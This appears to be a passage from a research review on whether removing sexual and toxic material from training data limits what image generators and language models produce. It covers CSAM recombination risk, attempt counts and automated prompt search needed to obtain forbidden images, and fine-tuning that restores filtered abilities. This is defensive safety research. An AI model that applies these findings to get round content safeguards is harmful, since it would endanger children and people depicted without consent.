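*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) and *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) both used a collection of about 4,700 prompts from real users that often lead to inappropriate images. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used 1,334 prompts, most of them sexual, from several sources. All three papers generated ten images per prompt and used classifiers to judge the images.

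| Comparison | Prompts | Unfiltered version | Filtered version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe Latent Diffusion* | Sexual | 35% (1.4) | 29% (2.0) | Down 17% |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion* | All categories | 39% (1.4) | 40% (2.0) | Almost none |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion* | A country or nationality and "body" | 36% (1.4) | 12% (2.0) | Down 67% |
| Brack and colleagues | Sexual | 29% (1.5) | 23% (2.0) | Down 21% |
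| Wu and colleagues | Mostly sexual | 21% (1.5) | 14% (2.1) | Down 31% |

The reductions on sexual prompts are close to those in *No Safe Dose*, but they are weaker evidence about filtering because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder and trained on images selected for their appearance, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. A different encoder alone can change the unsafe rate by several points, so the new encoder could account for a good part of the difference between versions, or could have hidden a larger effect of the filter.

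Brack and colleagues concluded that filtering only slightly reduced sexual images. They estimated that if someone tried 25 sexual prompts, the worst one would produce unsafe images 87 percent of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 86 percent with the filtered version 2.0. The filter would therefore do little to stop someone looking for a single prompt that works. The researchers argued that a model should learn from inappropriate images so that developers can later instruct it to avoid them. Three of them also worked on *No Safe Dose*, which instead recommends filtering as one safeguard among several.

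Some prompts that don't mention sex still produce nudity despite the filter. Wu and colleagues found that version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images than version 1.5 when prompts used explicit words, but still produced nude women when prompted for pictures in the style of William-Adolphe Bouguereau, a nineteenth-century painter known for his nudes. A prompt naming the erotic comic artist Milo Manara produced exposed bodies even with the words "with clothes" included. The filter may have missed many artistic nudes, or the encoder may have linked these names to nudity before Stability AI trained the generator. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) also found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity.

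The largest reduction was for prompts that did not ask for nudity. *Safe Latent Diffusion* used prompts such as "Japanese body" for 50 countries. In the unfiltered version's training data, over 90 percent of the images closest to "Japanese body" were explicit, compared with an average of 22 percent across all the countries. The model had learned this association, so an innocent request could easily produce an image of a naked woman. In the filtered version, the share of unsafe images for these prompts fell by two-thirds.

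This complicates the claim in *No Safe Dose* that contamination is invisible to ordinary users. The 1,000 harmless prompts in that experiment may have avoided phrases that pornography uses heavily. Filtering may matter a great deal to someone who types an ordinary phrase about Asian women, even if it does little for requests about landscapes and kitchens.

Later generators are harder to interpret because their developers disclose less. In Wu and colleagues' test, 11 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's images were unsafe, a lower share than version 2.1's, but Stability AI did not explain how it had prepared XL's training data. Kamachee and colleagues found that users seeking explicit images adopted XL and largely ignored version 2, so a low rate of unsafe images on a fixed set of prompts may be a poor guide to what people can get from a model after modifying it. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) found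 that the open generator PixArt-alpha seemed to suppress pornography but not other harmful images, which could reflect either filtering or later training.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Self-harm and hate rose fastest, while nudity stayed roughly flat. They think developers may have filtered sexual material and paid less attention to other unsafe material. Some of the overall rise could be because newer models can convincingly draw scenes that older ones could not.

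## Does removal change what language models write?

Language models trained on filtered text write less of what the filter removed, at least before post-training. But nearly all the experiments filtered "toxic" text, a category that mixes sexual content with insults, threats and hate. No published study appears to have compared two language models that differed only in whether their training data included sexually explicit text. Stranisci and Hardmeier, who surveyed how developers filter, leave the link between filters and model behaviour to future work. The evidence is therefore less direct for text than for images, where *No Safe Dose* at least reported sexual content and nudity separately.

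Comparing models that companies have released does not show whether removing sexually explicit material changes what models write. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) sorts text by successive OpenAI models into topics and counts those in which words such as "rape" are prominent. It finds fourteen such topics in models from GPT-2 to text-davinci-002, one in text-davinci-003, and none in later models. These results do not show that OpenAI's removal of erotic text from GPT-4's training data caused the decline, because most of the decline came before GPT-4 and OpenAI was changing its post-training over the same period. The study also tracks text about sexual violence, which is not the same as erotica.

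### Training on text filtered at different thresholds

The most detailed experiment, from 2023, used models that are tiny by current standards. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the data at a time. They measured toxicity with Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw trained it on forum comments that people had labelled for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on identity.

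The C4 documents that Perspective rated as highly toxic scored 4.6 times the corpus average for sexually explicit content, so a toxicity filter removes a good deal of sexual text along with abuse.

The researchers started from a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter, removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold, and trained a model on the rest. Each model then continued thousands of short openings from web text, 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of these continuations was toxic (a Perspective score of 0.5 or more). The last two columns show the change in performance, relative to the unfiltered model, at recognising toxic text and answering questions after further training on each task.

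| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic text after ordinary openings | Toxic text after toxic openings | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | – | – |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | 84.3% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
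| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | 31.8% | 74.7% | −1.8% | Not reported |

Stricter filters led to less toxic output, but the mildest one, which removed the most toxic 2.3 percent of the data, made no difference. Removing about half that share of images cut an image generator's unsafe output by a fifth. A likely reason the text filter had no effect is that it left so much similar material behind, with another 22 percent of the data scoring between 0.5 and 0.95 for toxicity.

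The percentages look high because they count an opening if any of its 25 continuations was toxic. If every ordinary opening carried the same risk, the unfiltered model would produce a toxic continuation about 2.1 percent of the time, and the model with the strictest filter about 0.9 percent. Openings differ in risk, so these figures are rough, but they are closer to what someone would see from a single request.

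Filtering also made the models slightly worse at recognising toxic text, which matters to developers who want to use a model for moderation. Removing the *least* toxic 8 percent of the data improved recognition by 1.4 percent, but it also raised a combined score for toxic output by 15.6 percent. The recognition tests covered hate speech, stereotypes and offensive remarks, so they don't show whether removing pornography makes a model worse at recognising pornography.

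Longpre and colleagues note that the loss in question answering may come from having less data rather than from losing toxic data in particular. But a quality filter that kept only 73 percent of C4 improved question answering by 1.2 percent. The effect of losing data may also depend on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor, although it studied filters for quality, not sexual content.

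All four versions of the quality filter increased toxic output, by 7 to 11 percent on the combined score. Developers also can't count on a quality filter to remove pornography. This experiment used a classifier that Google also used for its PaLM model. The pages it scored high had about as much sexually explicit content as the pages it scored low, even though Luccioni and Viviano had found few sexual terms on the pages most like Wikipedia.

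### The word list is the closest test

C4's word list comes closest to a filter for sexual content, though it includes insults and slurs as well as many sexual words. Removing every document that contained a listed word cut the share of toxic results after ordinary prompts from 41.8 to 31.8 percent, a reduction of about a quarter. After toxic prompts, the share fell only from 84.6 to 74.7 percent, or about an eighth.

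The researchers repeated the test on the Pile, a corpus that combines web pages with books, academic papers, computer code and other sources. Filtering with the word list reduced the rate from 44.4 to 33.6 percent after ordinary openings and from 88.9 to 76.1 percent after toxic ones. In both corpora, the filter reduced the rate by a larger proportion when the opening was ordinary than when it was already toxic. This would be expected if removal reduces a model's tendency to write toxic text more than its ability to do so.

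Most of the text that the word list removed was probably not pornography, though. The list removed 21 percent of C4 and 29 percent of the Pile, whereas Mendu and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of Common Crawl pages were toxic sexual pages. The removal of insults may account for much of the effect. In C4, filtering at a Perspective threshold of 0.7 gave a similar overall reduction while removing only 14 percent of the data. That comparison favours Perspective, because the researchers also used it to judge the results.

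Like other classifiers trained on online comments, Perspective is probably poor at recognizing erotic writing. If the word list reduced graphic love scenes written in polite language, this test could have missed the reduction.

The researchers also trained a model on the Pile without its books, which were more profane and sexual than the other sources and more likely to include erotic fiction than the patents or medical abstracts. Removing the books cut the data by 7 percent and lowered the combined score for toxic output by 6 percent, compared with 28 percent for the word list. It also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7 percent. The effect on toxic output may have been fairly small because the web pages still contained plenty of similar text.

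These numbers come from one training run per filter, so small differences may be due to chance. In the Pile, for example, the 0.9 threshold produced fewer toxic results after toxic openings than the stricter 0.7 and 0.5 thresholds, which is hard to explain as a real effect. The broad trend is more reliable than any single comparison. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise recognising toxic text and use later methods to limit toxic output.

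### Filtering a corpus that already had a word-list filter

An earlier experiment shows what a classifier can add after a word list. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the ordinary version of C4, which the word list had already filtered. They then filtered the data further with Perspective, using much lower thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The strictest kept only 22 percent of the documents.

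With no further filtering, the model produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 44 percent of ordinary openings and 87 percent of toxic ones. With the strictest filter, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. That filter removed almost four-fifths of a corpus that was already fairly clean, but the model could still continue toxic openings with more toxic text.

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the output, and they agreed that filtering made it less toxic. But once the output was fairly clean, people often disagreed with Perspective's remaining high scores, so some of the toxicity that seems to remain after filtering may be false positives.

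*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result with a different kind of filter. The researchers wrote harmful trigger phrases, used an existing language model to calculate how likely each phrase was to follow a given document, and removed the documents that made the phrases likely. Models trained on the remaining text were less likely to generate harmful text and did marginally worse on standard language tests. Part of that loss occurred because the tests contained hate speech, which the filtered models were worse at predicting.

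### Adding toxic text on purpose

These experiments mostly tested base models, but the public usually uses models that have been post-trained. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether toxic text in the pretraining data might make a model easier to correct during post-training.

They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five, while the amount of C4 stayed the same. The researchers trained each version twice. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

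- putting an instruction to be respectful in the prompt
- steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it writes
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers
- direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers

The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained on 10 percent. Perspective scored toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. Toxigen is a set of texts about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts is the collection of web-text openings that the earlier studies used.

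| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

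Before correction, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but it was less toxic after any of the corrections. This advantage was large for steering and preference optimisation but small for supervised fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10 percent 4chan text. Above that, it rose again but stayed below that of the C4-only model.

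### Why toxic text might make a model easier to correct

The proposed explanation is about how a model stores concepts. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. Shifting the activations along that direction, which is called steering, can make the model's text more or less toxic.

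A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so some have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over every other concept j

Here v_i and v_j are the unit-length directions of the two concepts. The product is 0 if the directions are at right angles and has an absolute value of 1 if they lie along the same line. If a model's direction for toxicity lies close to its direction for informal speech, steering the model away from toxicity would also make it stiff and formal. If the directions were further apart, one could remove the toxicity and keep the informal tone.

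The researchers first tested the idea on a very small model that had to represent twelve patterns in only four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, those patterns were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added more examples of them, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average.

They then looked for the same effect in the larger models by training simple classifiers to tell from the activations of one part of the model at a time whether a text was toxic. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model with 25 percent 4chan text. This average gain is small, but the gain was larger for a few parts, and steering acts only on the 30 parts where the classifiers are most accurate.

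The experiment has several weaknesses as an argument against filtering. The researchers kept the amount of C4 fixed, so the models with 4chan text also trained on more text in total. They did not train another model with the same amount of harmless forum posts, which would have shown whether toxicity or just informal conversation helped. Strong steering damaged the 10 percent model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. A fairer comparison is between the 10 percent model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 10 percent model still did better on Toxigen, with less damage to its text prediction, but worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

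The researchers also tested 200 adversarial prompts with an automated attack. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent of the time on the model trained on some 4chan text. With so few prompts, that gap could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time on both models.

The result may not hold for sexually explicit text. The 4chan posts came from the forum's politics board, and the tests measured toxicity in general, with one focused on hostility towards minority groups. A model might also need to learn from some erotica before a developer can steer it cleanly away from erotica. But pornography may be distinct enough from other writing that the model needs only a few examples, or it may learn the concept well enough from sex education and romance novels. Li and colleagues leave other kinds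 of unwanted text to future work.

### Filtering alone did not give the safest model

Maini and colleagues tested a filter together with ordinary safety training. They trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on unfiltered web text and the other only on pages with a harm score of 0, the safest of their six levels. They then trained both models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they trained both on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals.

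After the mathematics training, the unfiltered model complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests and the filtered model with 43.8 percent. Models also trained on examples of refusals, moral lessons and rewritten versions of the harmful pages complied less often than either. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Even a mild romantic situation was enough for a score of 1, so the filter removed a lot of harmless text and variety. The researchers did not compare this with removing the same amount of text at random. The harmful requests also ranged from malware to harassment, so the 5-point difference may not apply to sexual requests.

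The test also measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, whereas a pornography filter is meant to limit how well the model can write pornography. If a filtered model answered a request for a pornographic story with a clumsy, barely explicit one, a test of compliance might count that as a failure of the filter, even though a developer who wanted to remove the ability to write good erotica might call it a success.

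Other work gives some evidence that filtered models can still learn to respond properly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data, token by token, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that developers could still train the filtered models in how to behave on medical topics. A model may need to recognise a subject to refuse requests about it, but it doesn't seem to need detailed knowledge of it.

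### Knowledge, manner and readiness to comply

Filtering has worked much better in some experiments than in others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology and found the missing knowledge hard to restore. They also tested models from Maini and colleagues and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further harmful training. The filtered models were also vulnerable to prompts that opened with examples of the unwanted behaviour.

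O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative. Some unwanted output depends on precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, such as the details of a laboratory procedure. If a developer removes those documents, the model has nowhere else to learn the details. Other unwanted output depends on a propensity, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request. A propensity requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from all kinds of text. On this view, filtering can durably remove the knowledge but not the propensity.

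The work on medical text supports the half of the explanation about knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that their largest filtered models did about as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The effect grew as the models got larger. No experiment on toxic text has found an effect nearly as large.

The claim about propensities needs some qualification, because filtering does change them in base models. The experiments on toxicity thresholds all found this, as did *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which removed most discussion of AI from the corpus of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. When asked to choose between a responsible and a harmful action for an AI assistant in various scenarios, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the filtered model.

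But adding text was more effective than removing it. When the researchers left the corpus unfiltered and added stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9 percent. Adding the documents and filtering the corpus gave about the same result. After post-training, even a model trained on extra stories about AI systems behaving badly chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. That resembles the 4chan result, although the two experiments measured very different things.

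A more careful version of the hypothesis is that filtering makes the base model write in an unwanted way less often, but that later training affects this at least as much and can bring the unwanted writing back. Later training can restore missing knowledge, however, only by supplying the facts.

### On which side does erotic writing fall?

Erotic writing seems to depend mostly on style rather than rare facts. A model can learn anatomy from medical pages, sexual acts from sex education and news, and how to build tension between two characters from ordinary romance novels. Pornography largely adds a style, meaning which details to dwell on, which words to use, and how long to keep going. Whether a model turns a kiss into a graphic scene also depends on its tendencies rather than its knowledge.

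There are exceptions. The slang of a small online community or the conventions of an unusual fetish may appear in only a few explicit documents, much as the details of a laboratory procedure may appear in only a few texts. Removing those documents might leave a model unable to write such material convincingly. Removal could have the same effect on the double meanings in reggaeton lyrics, if a filter found them all. A filter might therefore remove specialised erotica thoroughly but leave the ability to write an ordinary explicit scene nearly intact.

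If this is right, filtering out explicit text makes a base model less likely to write it but leaves most of its ability to do so, though the prose may be blander. The word-list results are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they are for toxicity rather than sexual content.

### An experiment that would tell

A direct test would train at least three models, each on a different version of the same corpus. The first version would be complete. The second would omit only lawful sexually explicit text and keep the insults, threats and sex education. The third would omit an equal amount of other text, matched for source and length, to show how much of any effect comes from having less data.

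*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) shows why that last model matters. Removing the 3.39 percent of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small corpus significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. Shrinking the corpus therefore explains the loss in performance but not the drop in bias, which came from removing toxic text in particular.

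The researchers would then need to measure each model's tendency to write explicit material separately from its ability to do so. Counting how often each model continues ordinary story openings with explicit material would be enough to measure tendency. To measure ability, the researchers could ask people who read erotica to judge each model's explicit scenes without knowing which model wrote them.

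Evaluators should score explicitness and quality separately, because a weak model may fail at both. *Prototype Language Models* (2026), which describes a way of steering a trained model, scores both from 0 to 2. But in one of its examples, a garbled description of a set of sexual images gets the highest explicitness score, although it reads like a bad research summary. A usable scale would have to distinguish writing about sex from writing meant to arouse.

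The most informative step would be to train all the models further on a small number of erotic stories. If writing erotica is mainly a matter of style, the filtered model should catch up after a few dozen or a few hundred stories. If it depends on knowledge found only in explicit text, the filtered model should remain worse for much longer, especially on themes the stories don't cover. The researchers should also give all the models the same post-training to test whether the filtered one is harder to teach to refuse, as the 4chan experiment would suggest.

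A small version of this experiment would need little compute. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 data-centre processors, which is less than 200 processor-hours. Training three such models three times each, to allow for chance, would take fewer than 1,800 processor-hours. At the size Tice and colleagues used, one model takes about 20,000 processor-hours, so the same nine runs would take about 180,000. The larger version would still be worth doing, because Rathi and Radford found that removing knowledge works better as models grow, and a small model might write poor erotica whatever its training data contained.

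## Can a model recombine what is left into what was removed?

Image generators can often draw two things together after learning each from separate pictures, so a model may still be able to draw a combination even if developers delete every picture of it. This matters most for CSAM, because developers must remove it but may lawfully keep both ordinary photographs of children and adult pornography.

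### How generators combine what they learned separately

Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, or composition for short. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) defines it as a model's ability to correctly draw combinations of concepts that are missing from its training data, when each concept appears there separately.

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) uses a cow jumping over a candlestick as one of its test scenes. Only two captions in the training data mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, and neither described a cow jumping over anything. A model can still attempt the scene because it can learn from other pictures what cows, candlesticks and jumping look like. The paper also examined the numbers that two image generators compute as they produce a picture. The numbers for different animals were much more similar to each other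 than to those for actions, styles or foods. That separation may help a model put a new animal into a familiar action.

A model's ability to combine parts depends on how well it has learned each one. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studied image generators trained on simple artificial images. The models first memorised the training images, then learned to draw combinations less and less like them. Their ability to combine parts depended on the product of their skill at each part, so it appeared quite suddenly. For example, if a drawing must get three features right and the errors are independent, a model that gets each feature right half the time will get all three right 12.5 percent of the time. A model that gets each right 90 percent of the time will get all three right 73 percent of the time.

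The same arithmetic suggests that if filtering out pictures of one ingredient halves the model's skill at drawing it, the model's success at drawing the combination also halves, rather than falling to zero.

A model can also fail to combine two concepts even when it has seen both in training. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), a model trained with incomplete labels drew a big red triangle when asked for a big blue one. It had fallen back on the closest picture in its training data.

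### Why removing CSAM alone may not be enough

United States law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Hash-matching removes only known images that meet this definition, so it leaves adult sexual content and non-sexual pictures of children in the training data. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) warns that some models can combine the two, even if the training data contained no CSAM.

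The small amount of CSAM in web datasets supports the same conclusion. If the share of unsafe images largely determines how often a model produces them, as Friedrich and colleagues found, deleting such a small share would probably change a model's general abilities very little. Deleting these images does keep the model from reproducing pictures of particular victims.

Thorn therefore advises developers of open models to make "best efforts" to keep images, videos and audio recordings of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and it rates the likely effect as significant. For tools that make people in a picture look younger, it recommends leaving out the adult sexual content instead, because such a tool has to learn what children look like.

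When Thorn published this advice, nobody had tested it on realistic images. Thorn supported it with *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* and a similar study of language models, both of which used artificial tasks. A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that recombination was still a real risk and that more companies needed measures against it, for text as well as images and sound.

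Thorn also suggests an indirect check that avoids illegal images. A developer can test separately whether a model draws adult sexual content and whether it draws realistic children. If it does both well and is generally good at combining concepts, it may also be able to produce CSAM. Thorn treats this as only an indication, because researchers don't yet know when models can combine what they have learned.

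### An experiment with children wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues were the first to test whether removing images of children achieves its purpose. They could not lawfully generate CSAM, so they used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in, with the glasses representing the sexual content. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see that person as a child.

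Researchers trained image generators from scratch on 2.3 million images from CC3M and 34.3 million from LAION-Face. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on the images left after a filter had removed those of children. They kept the two models as similar as they could in other respects. People then rated how confident they were that each generated image showed a child wearing glasses, and estimated the age of the youngest person in it.

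Ideally, no request would ever produce the forbidden image. Nobody can try every possible request, so Creţu and colleagues measured how many attempts it takes to succeed. Let r be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − r)^n. The difficulty is then the smallest n for which the chance of at least one success reaches a chosen level α:

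1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α

When α = 0.9, the difficulty is the number of attempts needed for at least a 90 percent chance of success. If r is 0.6, two attempts give 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent and three give 93.6 percent, so the difficulty is 3. If r is 0.2, ten attempts give 89.3 percent and eleven give 91.4 percent, so the difficulty is 11. With a third of the success rate, the user needs only eight more attempts.

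Creţu and colleagues used a stricter level of 95 percent for their results.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images of children before filtering | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| Images of children after filtering | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed after an automated search for better requests | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
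| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after further training | 11.3 years | 9.9 years |

The percentages of child images are estimates from samples that people labelled. The ages are averages over only the pictures that raters judged to show a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made the combination harder to generate. On a seven-point scale, it lowered raters' confidence that the images showed a child wearing glasses by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. But a user needed at most 12 attempts to get such an image, only a few more than with the unfiltered models. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22 to 24 percent per attempt, and nine attempts to about 28 to 31 percent.

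These success rates are far too high for real protection. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might want success to take, for example, 20 years. If making and checking each image took ten seconds, that would allow about 63 million attempts. For a small success rate r, it takes roughly 3/r attempts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, so the rate would have to be about one in 21 million.

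The clearest effect was on age. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, Creţu and colleagues estimate that filtering made the people shown look 7 to 8 years older, or about 6.5 years older with the automated search. The filter may have missed teenagers more often than small children, leaving the model with mostly older examples. But the legal definition covers everyone under 18, so a sexual image of someone who appears to be 15 would still be CSAM.

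Further training on images of children removed most of the remaining protection. The filtered CC3M model then needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the filtered and unfiltered LAION-Face models needed the same number. The age gap shrank to about three years. Creţu and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers and none to open-weight models.

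### Is the stand-in a fair test?

A child wearing glasses is probably easier for a model to generate than CSAM. Glasses are small, always sit in the same place, and don't change the rest of the picture. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that their images all contained faces, often without showing the body. They had hoped that glasses would be a close enough substitute, but the law prevents them from checking. Generating CSAM could take many more than 12 attempts.

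The stand-in may also have been easier because the model didn't have to combine separate concepts. The filter missed about 9,800 images of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. If 2 percent of those children wore glasses, the filtered models still trained on roughly 200 and 10,000 images of children wearing glasses, which they were supposed never to have seen. A dataset screened for CSAM should contain far fewer examples of the forbidden combination. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when a filter misses some images than about whether a model can combine concepts.

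Creţu and colleagues ran another test that comes closer to a perfect filter. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that did not exist when the model was trained. Neither the name nor descriptions of the character produced it, which suggests that removing every trace of something from the training data can stop people from getting it through requests alone. GLIDE's failure to draw recognisable people after OpenAI removed them from its data fits with this. But a child looks much more like an adult than Sprigatito looks like anything else, so a model trained without pictures of children might still come close to depicting one.

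The same test gives better evidence of composition. After Creţu and colleagues trained the model further on pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. In one variant with a scrambled name, though, the model could reliably place the character in a forest but not put glasses on it. A model may combine one pair of concepts easily and struggle with another, so a result about glasses may not hold for sexual content.

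### Would a larger dataset make filtering weaker or stronger?

Commercial generators train on far more images than CC3M or LAION-Face contains. Creţu and colleagues argue that filtering would protect those generators even less, because the same filter would miss more images of children and a larger model would generalise better. They point out that the combination took fewer attempts with LAION-Face, the larger collection.

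That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. After filtering, children appeared in about 2.1 percent of the LAION-Face images and 0.6 percent of the CC3M images. If the share of child images matters more than their number, as it did for unsafe images in general, LAION-Face's higher share could explain the difference, and a dataset of billions with the same share might give much the same result as one of millions.

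The argument about generalising is stronger. The models in the experiment were weak by commercial standards, and a model that draws each component better should also combine them better. Model size made little difference in Friedrich and colleagues' tests, but even their larger model was small.

The thousands of missed images reflect a limitation of the filter, not the experiment. Creţu and colleagues used the most sensitive detector their resources allowed, so their result fairly represents what a developer could have achieved with the tools they tested, though a better detector might improve it. They suggest finding out which images actually help a model learn to draw children, since a face in a distant crowd may contribute little. A detector could then focus on those images.

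They also tested filtering on its own. A company that monitors its service has more chances to notice someone who needs 12 attempts than someone who needs three, although a determined offender could spread the attempts over several accounts.

### Removing adult content instead

A developer can avoid training a model on both images of children and adult sexual content by removing either one. Creţu and colleagues tested only the removal of images of children. They considered "a person under 18" narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to define and therefore hard to filter. Thorn similarly says the meaning of "pornographic" depends heavily on context and warns that careless definitions can worsen discrimination against marginalised groups.

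A clear definition doesn't make something easy to detect, though. A person's eighteenth birthday is an exact boundary, but a photograph doesn't show whether they have reached it. Creţu and colleagues found that their raters didn't always agree about whether a picture showed a child, and even their best detector missed some children and wrongly flagged many other images. The definition of an explicit image is vaguer, but most pornography clearly meets it.

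Removing adult content would probably remove less data than filtering out children. LAION's detector flagged about 3 percent of LAION-5B as adult content, whereas the filter for children removed about 27 percent of each collection. The filter for children also affected how the models drew related subjects, such as mothers. Removing adult content also has drawbacks, but a generator that has to illustrate school textbooks or advertise family holidays would lose much less from it than from the removal of children.

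Removing explicit images would also support a usage policy that forbids pornography, and it would reduce one ingredient of both sexual images of children and NCII of adults, which combines a real person's likeness with nudity. Removing images of children does nothing to prevent NCII of adults. But it makes more sense for a developer whose policy allows sexual images of adults, because removing explicit images would take away a capability the product is meant to have.

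The main doubt about this option is whether a model can learn sexual content from what remains. Friedrich and colleagues trained an image generator on data with nothing flagged, and it still produced unsafe images, although sexual content and nudity were the categories that depended most on the share of unsafe training images. A model may learn much of what it needs from swimwear, classical art and medical pictures. Removing adult content therefore has the same problem as removing images of children, since a filter that takes out the obvious examples leaves related images the model can learn from.

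A developer could reduce both ingredients. If success at the combination is the product of the two skills, as it was on artificial images, cutting each skill to a third would cut that success to a ninth, which is still far from one in 21 million. Reducing both would also remove a lot of useful material, and Thorn itself warns that cleaning a dataset too heavily can reduce a model's other abilities.

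Developers who remove adult content still need dedicated tools and expert review to find CSAM. Thorn reports that general adult-content filters may miss signals specific to it.

Researchers could compare the two options lawfully using harmless concepts, such as dogs and hats. They would train one model on data with every picture of a dog in a hat removed, which would show whether removing only the combination is enough. They would train a second model on data without any dogs and a third on data without any hats. Checking the pictures by hand would avoid the weakness in the glasses experiment, where some examples of the combination may have remained. If one of the concepts had a vague boundary, the experiment would also show how much a vague definition weakens a filter.

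Such an experiment still couldn't establish how a model behaves with CSAM. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, proposes looking for and weakening the components inside models that enable them to combine adult and child concepts. Researchers could begin this work without access to illegal images. Direct tests may become possible in the United Kingdom. According to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the act allows a minister to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators adapted to produce CSAM, for purposes such as testing their capabilities.

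## Does removal hold when anyone can modify the model?

Filtering explicit material out of the training data makes an open-weight model less useful for generating sexual content, but it can't stop people who have the model's parameters from training it further on that material. The protection lasts only while doing so is more trouble than most people will go to.

### A missing ability has to be taught again

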